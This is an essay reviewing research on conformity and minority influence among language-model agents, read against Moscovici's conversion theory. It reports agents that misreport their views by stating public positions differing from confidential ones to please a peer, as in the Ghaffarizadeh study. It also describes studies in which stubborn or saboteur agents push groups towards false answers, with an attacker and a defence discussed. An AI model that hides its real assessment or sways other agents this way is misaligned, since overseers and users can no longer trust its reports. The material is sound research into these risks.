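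The study also lacks a majority condition. Conversion theory predicts that seven agents arguing for the false answer would produce the opposite pattern, with much public agreement and little private change. If seven agents produced the same gap between public agreement and private change as three did, the gap would reflect how these models talk rather than minority influence.

Conversion theory describes how people come to agree with a minority as well as how many do, so other results in the paper allow a closer test. Ruth, who turns against slug pellets in private, knows that she is siding with two people against eight. Huang and colleagues used saved logs to ask agents, at the end of discussions with three fixed-position agents, what they believed and which answer the group had settled on. Of the agents that gave the false answer as their own, 92.4 per cent said the group had chosen it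 too. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents were conforming to a perceived consensus. That explanation is closer to the objective-consensus approach, in which people accept a view because many others hold it, than to validation.

Most agents had changed their answers by then, so their view of the group might be a result of the change rather than its cause. But the false answer probably looked like the group's answer well before the end. If the three fixed-position agents argued for it in every round, they and the ordinary agents together sent about 4.4 messages per round in its favour. A rough calculation from the published averages gives at most 2.4 per round rejecting it. So although the fixed-position agents were a minority, most of the messages that took a side supported the false answer. In Moscovici's experiments, by contrast, participants heard two people say "green" while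 nearly everyone else went on saying "blue".

The agents also seem to have had little to validate. A participant in the blue-slide experiment could look at the slide again, and Ruth could read the packet. Huang and colleagues' agents could only consult what their model had learned in training, which for most of these questions favoured the true answer. The fixed-position agents had no evidence to offer either, since they had been instructed not to invent citations. Careful checking should therefore have made the others less likely to accept the falsehood.

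### Speaking first, changing later

According to conversion theory, people's private judgement changes while they still resist in public. The 1969 blue-slide experiment seemed to support this, because participants who had never called a slide green were more likely than the others to call the disks green afterwards.

Among agents the relation was reversed. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer before a round and spoke first in it, so they had heard nothing new when they spoke. Of those that corrected the false claim, 1.8 per cent held the false answer after the round, compared with 27.8 per cent of those that endorsed it. Agents that resisted openly were the least likely to change in private, and public agreement came before private change.

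Agents with the true answer endorsed the false claim in fewer than 3 per cent of their turns, so endorsements can account for only a small part of the change. It is also unclear whether endorsing a claim makes an agent believe it, since an agent about to change its answer might be more likely to do both. Huang and colleagues say that only a controlled intervention could settle the question. For example, researchers could insert an endorsement into an agent's messages and compare its next private answer with that of an agent whose messages they left unchanged.

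### When the minority stops being one

The ordinary agents also seem to have spread the false answer among themselves. An agent that didn't hold it had a 9 per cent chance of adopting it in the next round if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66 per cent chance if five or more did. Agents couldn't see each other's private answers, so any influence must have come through their messages, including the hedged ones.

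Some of this rise may come from differences between the questions. When a model is unsure of an answer, many of its agents will adopt the false one, and the remaining agents are just as unsure and so likely to follow, whatever their neighbours say. Huang and colleagues compared agents within each model and kept the number of fixed-position agents the same, but that doesn't control for differences between questions.

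The false answer didn't remain a minority view, however it spread. By the end of a discussion with three fixed-position agents, about four of the seven ordinary agents also gave the false answer in private, bringing the total to about seven out of ten. With one fixed-position agent, the total was about five out of ten. An agent that changed its answer late was therefore joining half the group or more. An experiment that starts with a minority can end up measuring majority influence, and separating the two requires a record of which agents held which answer at each step.

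### One source, three sources and a larger group

Conversion theory's rivals would explain these numbers without a special process for minorities. Error rose from 44.8 to 60.5 per cent as the number of fixed-position agents went from one to three. In social impact theory's power law, that rise gives an exponent of about 0.27, somewhat below the 0.38 that Latane found with signatures on a newspaper questionnaire. The exponent is only an illustration, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any two such points, and adding fixed-position agents also reduced the number of ordinary ones from nine to seven. But the returns clearly diminished, since one fixed-position agent produced 74 per cent as much error as three.

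Social impact theory predicts the effect of audience size less well. It holds that people facing the same source share its impact, so an agent with eight like-minded companions should be much harder to convert than an agent alone. Huang and colleagues tested this by pairing one fixed-position agent with one ordinary agent. The ordinary agent ended with the false answer 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent in groups of ten discussing the same questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. If impact fell with the square root of audience size (an exponent of 0.5), the figure for groups of ten should have been about 15 per cent. Even an exponent of 0.27 implies about 25 per cent.

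The averages hide large differences between models. Companions made gpt-oss-120b less likely to give the false answer, which it gave 83.3 per cent of the time alone and 45.9 per cent in a group. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more likely to give it, with 46.7 per cent alone and 70.7 per cent in a group. The figures for individual models are rough because only ten questions came from each question set.

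The fixed-position agent did slightly better in these pairs, even though they had no majority or minority. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found strong influence from a single opposing answer. They had seven models classify texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal, then showed each model one opposing answer with an explanation and asked it to reconsider. They scored the shift in the model's answers from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and most pairs of models scored above 0.5. The shift depended more on which model received the opposing answer than on which model gave it. A request to reconsider may itself prompt a change, but a disagreeing agent evidently doesn't need a group or many rounds of repetition to change another agent's answer.

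Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, also found that a single stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group. They reached a different conclusion about group size, however, because in their analysis adding ordinary agents makes a takeover harder. As a defence, they propose reducing the trust that agents place in a likely attacker, since extra agents are costly to run. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a formula from sociology in which a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original belief, their current opinion and their neighbours' opinions.

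The formula shows where the two studies part. Suppose that everyone starts at 0, a fixed-position agent stays at 1, and an ordinary agent alone with it ends up at c. In a group of N agents that give all their neighbours equal weight, the ordinary agents settle at

b = c / [(N − 1) − c(N − 2)]

If c is set to 0.456 to match Huang and colleagues' results for pairs, a group of ten should settle at about 0.09, but they found 0.393. The comparison is loose because it treats the share of agents giving the false answer as an average opinion, but the difference is large. The formula gives 0.393 only if each ordinary agent puts about 77 per cent of the weight on the fixed-position agent and divides the other 23 per cent among the eight others.

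This is plausible because in Huang and colleagues' groups the fixed-position agent argued a definite case while many of the others hedged or changed the subject. Abedini and colleagues' own analysis also allows for it, since it shows that one agent can dominate if it is both stubborn and influential enough. Adding ordinary agents would then help only if they argued for what they knew.

### Fifty agents and four political questions

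Moscovici's followers often studied opinions, which have no correct answer for a model to remember. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) studied opinions on AI safety regulation, vaccine mandates, stricter immigration policy and aggressive action on climate change. Fifty agents running on Meta's Llama 3.2 held opinions on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten of them stayed at +2 throughout but wrote a new justification each round. The others started at −1, 0 or +1.

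In each of ten rounds, every ordinary agent read the opinions and justifications of all the others and could move by at most one step. Berjawi and colleagues ran each version 15 times and measured how far the ordinary agents had moved by the end. With ten fixed-position agents, the ordinary agents shifted by an average of 1.49 to 1.92 points, and on three of the topics almost all of them ended at +2. Most of the movement happened in the first three rounds, which is the minimum an agent starting at −1 needs to reach +2.

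But on three of the topics, the agents also moved towards agreement when there were no fixed-position agents. Apparently Llama 3.2 either already tends towards agreement or moves towards it through discussion. The table shows this drift and the size of each shift after subtracting it.

| Topic | Drift with no fixed-position agents | Two | Four | Six | Eight | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | +0.23 | +0.66 | +1.18 | +1.44 | +1.47 |
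| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | +0.35 | +0.89 | +0.94 | +1.06 | +1.23 |
| Immigration | 0.78 | +0.37 | +0.73 | +1.10 | +1.01 | +1.13 |
| Climate change | 0.77 | −0.16 | +0.28 | +0.74 | +0.85 | +1.15 |

Two fixed-position agents had a modest effect on three topics and a negative one on climate change, where the other agents moved less than they did without them. The negative figure may be chance, but it doesn't fit Berjawi and colleagues' statement that even two agents produced a measurable drift in their direction. At the other end of the table, subtracting the drift that happens without fixed-position agents may hide some of their effect, because agents that would have drifted most of the way to +2 anyway can't move much further.

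AI safety regulation is the easiest case to interpret because there was almost no drift. The second and third pairs of fixed-position agents each added more than the first pair, and the fifth pair added almost nothing. This looks more like Tanford and Penrod's S-shaped curve than the power law, in which the first sources add the most.

Berjawi and colleagues consider their findings compatible with Moscovici's account of consistent minorities, but their ordinary agents didn't share a majority view. About a third began neutral, a third mildly in favour and a third mildly against, so only the fixed-position agents had strong opinions. Moscovici was interested in how two people can move four who are sure they are right. Persuading the undecided is easier, and most theories of influence would predict it.

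The study also collected no private answers. Each agent gave one opinion per round, which the others then read, so the shifts could be compliance, conversion or a mixture. The instructions may also have encouraged shifts, because a model could read the rule that a new opinion "must differ from the previous one by at most one category step" as a request to change. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other wordings. They recommend repeating the experiment with the fixed-position agents at −2, where the model's own leaning would work against those agents.

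Berjawi and colleagues also found that the more fixed-position agents there were, the more the ordinary agents' justifications resembled theirs in wording. They argue that the ordinary agents adopted the minority's language more fully than its position, so the group looked more united than it was. That would be the reverse of Huang and colleagues' finding, in which the messages showed less agreement than the private answers. But similarity of wording and distance on an opinion scale are measured in different units, so it isn't clear what it means for one to have changed more than the other. Agents that come to support vaccine mandates will also naturally write more like other supporters.

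*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found no such capture of the group. Raising the share of stubborn agents to 10 per cent moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15, but it reduced agreement among the others. Among agents running on one Qwen model, for example, consensus fell from 91.4 to 70.4 per cent, while the average opinion moved by only about 0.03. Asch's dissenting partners similarly weakened the majority without winning anyone over. Whether fixed-position agents convert a group or only divide it may therefore depend on the design of the experiment.

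### Overturning a convention

Some striking figures for fixed-position agents come from naming games, in which agents try to choose the same word as a partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), the software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses the letter Q or M without seeing the other's choice. Agents are told that they gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. They see only their last few rounds.

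Groups playing this game soon settle on one letter. Different groups usually settle on the same letter, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention. They started groups with full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many of these agents it took to make the whole group switch.

| Model | Agents in the group | To overturn the weak convention | To overturn the strong convention |
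|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 | 16 |

One agent in 48 is a very small minority, but 16 in 24 is a majority, and the Llama 3.1 group abandoned the weak convention without any fixed-position agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25 per cent.

Later studies found that the threshold depends heavily on which convention is in place and where the fixed-position agents are in the network. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated that a fixed-position group of 3 per cent could move a large population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, while the reverse change needed more than 63 per cent, even though the fixed-position agents were equally persistent in both directions. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM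 populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few had many more connections than the rest. The median threshold was 3 per cent when the fixed-position agents had the most connections, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest.

A minority changes what the majority does in these games, but the majority is adopting a convention rather than a belief. Neither Q nor M is true, and an agent gains by choosing whichever letter it expects from its partner. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that an agent whose first choice didn't match its partner's switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time. Someone who moves from England to France and starts driving on the right has likewise changed their behaviour without being converted.

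Agents can also overturn each other's conventions without being stubborn. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed strong and weak models in equal numbers and started each model with its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". The agents had no instructions to keep their labels and earned no points for matching, but the groups most often settled on the strongest model's label. The researchers suggest that larger models more reliably repeat whatever is most common in their context, so their labels survive while smaller models change theirs.

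## The case that agents follow numbers and the cost of dissent

The view opposing conversion theory is that an agent's answer depends on how many others agree, who they are and the consequences of disagreeing with them openly. A minority has few members and often little status, so its members should usually adopt the majority's answer. Even an agent that seems to follow a persistent minority may be following what it believes is the majority. In Huang and colleagues' groups, nearly all the agents that ended with the false answer thought the group had chosen it.

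### How many others agree

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted Asch's experiment for 11 models. Before answering a multiple-choice reasoning question, each model read scripted answers from six other agents. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the five main models abandoned an average of 23.5 per cent of the answers they got right alone. Llama 3.1 405B abandoned 10.0 per cent and Gemma 2 27B 39.7 per cent.

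Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority in a condition where its members gave wrong answers for five rounds and then switched to the right one. The conformity rate here was the share of questions on which the model gave up a right answer of its own. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent as the majority shrank from six agents to three. The model was rejecting the answers of a group with a bad record, and it did so more often when all six agreed. This is not strong evidence that agents follow numbers, because a model that simply followed the most popular answer would have made fewer mistakes with six agents giving the right answer than with three.

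The smaller majorities also faced agents with the opposite record, which had been right before and were now wrong, so the size of the majority was not the only thing that changed. By contrast, the rate for another model, Qwen2 72B, rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent when one of the six agents disagreed with the others.

More recent models provide clearer evidence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill a blank in a sentence, such as one about a plain-looking soup that turned out to be surprisingly good. They then gave it a multiple-choice question containing two of the possible words. The model answered alone, and again after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen its less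 preferred word.

When the model had suggested both words itself, one participant made it choose the less-favoured word 22 percentage points more often, and ten participants raised the increase to 49 points. The effect levelled off after five participants, much as errors in Asch's experiment levelled off after three. The rise from one participant to ten gives an exponent of about 0.35 in social impact theory's power law, close to the 0.38 that Latané found with signatures on a questionnaire. However, the power law doesn't level off.

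The meaning of the word mattered at least as much as the number of people who chose it. With ten unanimous participants, the shift was 30 points for a word that the model hadn't suggested but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, 24 points for a looser match, and zero for a word that gave the sentence a different meaning. In this the models differed from Asch's students, who sometimes accepted lines they could see were wrong.

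A single participant had nearly half the effect of ten. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether the effect needs any participants. They asked six small open models a question, showed them six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked the question again.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
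| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The number of speakers had some effect. In a smaller test with two of the models, one named speaker changed 51.3 per cent of the right answers and six changed 62.7 per cent. But a single line with no speaker changed 91.6 per cent, and repeating it six times reduced the figure to 74.7 per cent. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence, whoever it comes from. Models might also take a line with no speaker as coming from the user, which could give it more authority than a stranger's opinion.

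In all these experiments the other participants were only text in a prompt, so none of them could disapprove of the model's answer. A model may still respond as if it had an audience, but informational influence seems more likely. That is hard to reconcile with Moscovici's view that majorities mainly produce compliance, because a model that changes its answer when nobody is watching appears to have done more than comply.

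### Who the others are

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that larger groups had more effect, but that the credibility of a group's label, such as "experts", mattered more than the group's size.

Labels can matter even when they are unrelated to expertise. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with a single correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the other participants as members of the same group or a different one.

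| How the groups differed | Conformity to the model's own group | Conformity to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, a majority from the model's own group had more than twice the influence of one from outside it. The difference was largest for the meaningless colours. Most of the gap came from models discounting outsiders, since belonging to the same group raised conformity by only 3 or 4 points. Self-categorization theory predicts that people also conform more to their own group, and the effect in people is much larger. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people accepted an obviously wrong answer 58 per cent of the time when it came from their own group and 8 per cent of the time when it came from another.

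The labels also lost most of their effect when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent. With labels, it averaged 8.1 per cent for the model's own group and 5.6 per cent for the other group, and neither figure differed significantly from that. Labels may therefore matter less for agents that reason before they answer.

These were large, unanimous majorities. An attacker who controls a few fixed-position agents could presumably benefit from giving them everyone else's group label, but the experiment didn't test such minorities.

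### What it costs to disagree

An agent that follows numbers and labels may be treating them as evidence about which answer is right. If it also responds to the cost of disagreeing, it is showing something closer to normative influence, because that cost is not evidence about the answer. Researchers disagree about whether models do this. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* explains conformity as a learned habit of deferring to expertise, since a model in such an experiment has no disapproval to fear. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) concludes that models do yield to social pressure, though the factors behind it vary greatly between models.

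Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, separated the risk of disagreeing from the effect of being outnumbered by using only two agents at a time. Both agents ran on the same model, and they discussed whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to take different sides. In some runs, the researchers gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a past obligation or a decision the other would later make about it. Nobody told the agents to agree, persuade each other or reach consensus.

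At each of its five turns, an agent stated its position publicly and also in a reply that it was told the other agent would never see. The first agent's two positions differed 39.9 per cent of the time when it had something to lose by disagreeing, and 2.8 per cent of the time when it did not. The other agent had nothing to lose, and its two positions almost never differed.

In the promotion scenario, one agent said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient. This is almost the same kind of compliance as in Kelman's experiments, where students agreed with a powerful speaker only under surveillance.

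The average hides very large differences between the ten models.

| Model | Gap when the cost came from the past | Gap when the cost lay in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
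| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The gap between an agent's public and confidential replies can be small because it disagreed both times or because it came to agree both times, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agent spoke its mind. A large gap is also hard to interpret as concealed belief, because the agent's role had supplied its reasons for disagreeing. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential reply as a second kind of output, not as the model's true opinion.

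*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* put larger groups under similar pressure to study pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. Each of the 100 scenarios involved a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. Of the 20 agents, 16 had instructions to oppose the policy privately, and the other four supported it. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in the discussion.

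The experimenter had told these agents that they "want to fit in and not be the difficult one", so they may just have been following instructions. Without that goal or a statement that other people seemed to support the policy, the range was 52 to 92 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1 to 52.4 per cent, while Kimi K2.7 hardly changed. The instructions explain much of the conformity in some models and very little in others.

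People who rated a sample of the scenarios found about 12 points more conformity than the automatic scoring had, which suggests that counting neutral remarks as conformity did not inflate these figures.

The agents also misjudged how many others agreed with them. After the discussion, agents running on three of the models privately estimated how much of the group opposed the policy. Their average estimates ranged from 42 to 66 per cent, but the true figure was 80 per cent. An agent can only count the opinions that others express, and most of the opponents in these groups did not express theirs.

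GPT-OSS-120B had one of the smallest gaps in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' study, but it conformed 91.9 per cent of the time here. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that how readily a model conforms depends heavily on the situation.

Conversion theory predicts that people will yield to numbers or power in public while keeping their own opinion, so neither these gaps between public and private answers nor a minority's failure to change public answers counts against it. It would count against the theory if a minority kept to its position and the others' private answers still didn't change.

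### Minorities that got nowhere

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* included an apparent failure of this kind. After two rounds of discussion, one participant objected to the policy and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. For seven of the eight models, public opposition rose by more than 30 points in at most 26 per cent of the scenarios, and in none of them for Kimi K2.7. The figure for GPT-4o was 48 per cent.

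However, the objector spoke only once, so the others had no consistency to notice. Most of them were already supposed to oppose the policy, which left few to convert. The experimenter asked for private views of the policy only before the discussion, so nobody knows whether the objection changed the minds of the four supporters.

The experimenter also tried stronger versions of the objection. When the objector mentioned speaking to several people with the same concerns, GPT-4o's rate rose to 64 per cent. When the objector announced an anonymous poll in which 80 per cent had opposed the policy, it fell to 25 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B also responded more to the vague mention of several people than to the poll. If agents simply followed numbers, the poll should have worked best.

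Soffer and colleagues tested a lone dissenter who gave the right answer, like the partner who cut errors to a quarter in Asch's experiment. A dissenter from the same group as the majority made no difference, but one from the other group strengthened the effect of the labels. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a dissenting outsider raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. When the majority were outsiders, a dissenter from the model's own group lowered it from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. An outsider's dissent apparently made the model side more with its own group, even though the outsider was right. But this dissenter also gave only a single answer and no argument.

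In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents more chance to argue. Teams of three or four agents solved logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The agents debated one character at a time, and each could then change its answer.

Agents that started in a correct majority were right after the debate more than 97 per cent of the time. Those that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4 per cent of cases when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in one of the teams, agents on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure. Some of it may be lack of ability, because an agent that got the answer wrong alone may not be able to follow a better argument.

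Two other results suggest that agents responded to more than the size of the majority. Agents that were alone in their initial answer kept it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. When agents followed arguments that another model had rated as sound, they ended up right more than 90 per cent of the time. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they improved the team's final accuracy more than any other kind of change. So a minority could succeed here if it had a good argument and its teammates could recognise it.

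### Experts and saboteurs in a ranking task

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that groups absorb a minority. Its experiments used exercises designed for human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. Four agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, and the team's answer was the majority vote of their final responses. The score was the total distance between each item's position in the team's ranking and in an expert ranking.

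In one version, a single agent had the experts' information. On the Moon task, the teams' error was about 80 per cent higher than that agent's error when it worked alone, whether or not the teams knew which member was the expert. The other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and looked for a compromise. In one discussion, the expert gave reasons for not moving a portable heater up the list, and another agent suggested eighth place as a middle position. Larger teams diluted the expert's knowledge more, as social impact theory would predict.

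Teams did worse when the expert accommodated the others' views and better when the others deferred to the expert. This gives some support to Moscovici's emphasis on keeping to a position, but these are correlations, and an expert might have given way because the discussion was already going badly.

Stronger models did better when they knew who the expert was. On 100 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, a team told which member had the most expertise on each question scored 36 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for its best member working alone. The team would have scored 47.5 per cent if it had always used the right answer when a member had it.

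In another version, no agent had expert information, but one was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team. The teams did almost as well as they did without a saboteur. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the habit of compromising, which diluted the expert's knowledge, also protected the team from bad advice.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose single fixed-position agent misled nearly half of the others. The task probably explains much of the difference, because agents can compromise on a ranking. Suppose three agents correctly rank water second, while the saboteur ranks it last. If the three move it down to fourth, two other items each move up a place. The saboteur has had some influence, but has added at most four places to the team's total error. When the question is who wrote a novel, an agent partly persuaded of the wrong answer still has to name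 one author. A final majority vote also hides partial influence, because a saboteur who wins over one member of a team of four may not change the result.

The saboteur also had a much harder case to argue. It had to defend the worst possible ranking, with the most useful items at the bottom, which even a model without expert information might recognise as absurd. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, chose plausible false answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou similarly found large shifts towards plausible words and none towards far-fetched ones.

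The number of rounds is a less likely explanation. Huang and colleagues' groups talked for longer, but most of their eventual error had appeared within four rounds. The saboteur experiment also used older, smaller models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini), though there is no obvious reason these would be harder to mislead. A fairer test of conversion would give the saboteur a plausible ranking and measure how much each of the other agents changed its ranking in private.

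### Replaying a hundred human discussions

The agents in these studies had scripted opponents or invented roles. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) starts from real disagreements. In 100 recorded chats, small groups of people had worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's pre-discussion answer, and let the agents talk. They ran on one DeepSeek model in either ordinary chat mode or reasoning mode.

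About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which made full agreement less likely in their groups. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke. Everyone ended with the same answer in 51.1 per cent of these groups, compared with 85.2 per cent of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. Only about a third of agents in chat mode, and a sixth in reasoning mode, kept the answer they started with.

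Minorities disappeared more often among the agents, but not always because their members adopted the majority's answer. In chat mode, 40.5 per cent of changes were towards the majority's current answer and 54.8 per cent were towards the correct one, with some changes counted in both figures. In reasoning mode, 85.6 per cent were towards the correct answer. An agent that is supposed to start from a person's mistake may instead solve the puzzle itself.

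Shao tested this by hiding the agents' messages from one another. In reasoning mode, the agents still all gave the same answer in 91.0 per cent of groups, so most of their agreement didn't depend on influence. In chat mode, agreement fell from 87.0 to 31.0 per cent. Seeing the messages raised the share of chat-mode groups that agreed on the right answer from 26.3 to about 55 per cent, but it also raised the share that agreed on a wrong one from 4.7 to 32.0 per cent.

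None of these agents had a fixed position, so the replay can't show what a minority that never gives in would achieve. Most of them gave up their starting answers, which suggests that ordinary agents seldom form such a minority. Without an instruction to hold out, a minority of agents may not last long enough to have the kind of influence Moscovici described.

Minorities of agents may last longer on questions of opinion, where the model has no correct answer to work out by itself. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents held on to their starting opinions more than the students had. The result is tentative because the discussion involved only five groups and 20 students.

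## Is it consistency that does the work?

Conversion theory attributes a minority's influence to its consistency, but an agent that never changes its position also repeats its claim in every round, sounds sure of it and keeps producing arguments for it. Any of these might have the same effect. Huang and colleagues had no inconsistent agents for comparison, so they could not separate these explanations. The 1969 blue-slide experiment did include an inconsistent minority.

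### Less influence than repetition predicts

The inconsistent accomplices in that experiment said "green" to 24 of the 36 slides. If influence rose in proportion to how often participants heard the word, this pair should have had two thirds of the effect of the pair who always said it. Participants answered "green" 0.25 per cent of the time with no accomplices and 8.42 per cent of the time with the consistent pair, so the prediction is

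0.25 + (2/3 × 8.17) = 5.7 per cent

The actual figure was 1.25 per cent, or about 20 "green" answers instead of 90 across eleven groups of four participants. The table repeats the calculation for Moscovici and Lage's 1976 experiment, which used the same kind of inconsistency.

| Source | "Green" answers, consistent source | Prediction from repetition | "Green" answers, inconsistent source |
|---|---|---|---|
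| Two accomplices, 1969 | 8.42% | 5.70% | 1.25% |
| Two accomplices, 1976 | 10.07% | 7.12% | 0.75% |
| Four accomplices, 1976 | 40.16% | 27.18% | 12.07% |

The majority also had much less influence than predicted, so any source seems to lose influence when it contradicts itself. The minorities lost a larger share of theirs, though.

These figures favour consistency but do not prove that it was the cause, because influence may not rise in proportion to repetition. If repetition alone explained the 1969 result, influence would have to rise with roughly the fifth power of the number of "green" answers. A smooth curve that steep is implausible, but a threshold somewhere between 24 and 36 repetitions would also fit the result.

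The inconsistent accomplices said "green" less often, but they also called the other 12 slides blue, openly agreeing with the participants. A pair who stayed silent on those 12 slides would have said "green" just as often as they did without taking anything back, but the experiment had no such condition.

### Patterned, rigid and flexible minorities

In 1974, Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki found a case where a minority that varied its answers had more influence than one that always gave the same answer, which suggests that consistency doesn't require repetition. As Butera and colleagues describe the experiment, participants saw bright and dim blue slides in random order and could name every colour they saw. In one condition, two accomplices always said "green". In two others, they followed a rule, saying "green" to the bright slides and "green-blue" to the dim ones, or the reverse.

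The accomplices who followed a rule drew more "green" answers than those who only repeated themselves. According to Simply Psychology's online summary, *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, the rule-followers influenced about a fifth of trials, while a minority whose answers followed no pattern had no influence. Both rules worked, so the accomplices didn't succeed just by saying "green" to whichever slides looked greener.

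Someone whose answer changes with the brightness of a slide must be looking at it, while someone who always says "green" may not be. Similarly, if the two gardeners objected to slug pellets only in wet weeks, when hedgehogs come out to feed, Ruth might conclude that they had studied the matter. Participants thought the accomplices who followed a rule were more confident, and saw colours better than they did themselves. The extra influence may therefore have come from apparent confidence or competence as much as from consistency. "Green-blue" is also a more believable description of a blue slide than "green".

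Gabriel Mugny kept a minority's consistency the same and varied how rigidly it argued. In experiments reported in 1982, people read texts from minorities such as ecologists and antimilitarists. The rigid version contained slogans "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while the flexible version was only "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers considered both versions equally consistent, but the flexible one generally had more manifest influence. On indirect measures, the two versions usually had equal influence.

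Mugny explained this by distinguishing the people in power from the rest of the population. A minority has to refuse compromise with those in power, or nobody will see it as an alternative. The same refusal can put off the ordinary people it needs to persuade. In the garden, the pair might reject every deal the chairman offers but still sympathise with Ruth about her lettuces.

The flexible and rigid minorities were equally consistent, so consistency can't explain why the flexible ones had more direct influence. It could explain why both had similar indirect influence, which matters more to conversion theory. In some of the studies, however, rigid minorities lost influence when people could attribute the rigidity to the minority members' personalities.

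*Compliance, conversion and the Asch paradigm* (Mugny, 1984) reports an optical-illusion experiment in which an easy explanation weakened the minority's influence even more. The source gave the 120 participants consistently wrong answers, but the minority lost its influence when Mugny mentioned illusions. Consistency is therefore not enough if people can explain the disagreement in another way.

### What an agent could detect in a transcript

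People watch a minority hold out over time and may be impressed by its courage, but a language model receives the discussion as a single text each time it answers. It might respond to repetition, because a claim that appears twelve times takes up more of the context than one that appears twice, or to confident wording such as "definitely". It might instead compare the messages under one name, find that they agree and infer that the speaker is committed or has good evidence, which is the only one of these responses that resembles what Moscovici described.

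An agent can judge another agent's consistency only from messages that are still in its context. In Huang and colleagues' groups, the context was limited to five rounds, so an agent that argued for the true answer in round 2 and the false one ever since would look perfectly consistent by round 8.

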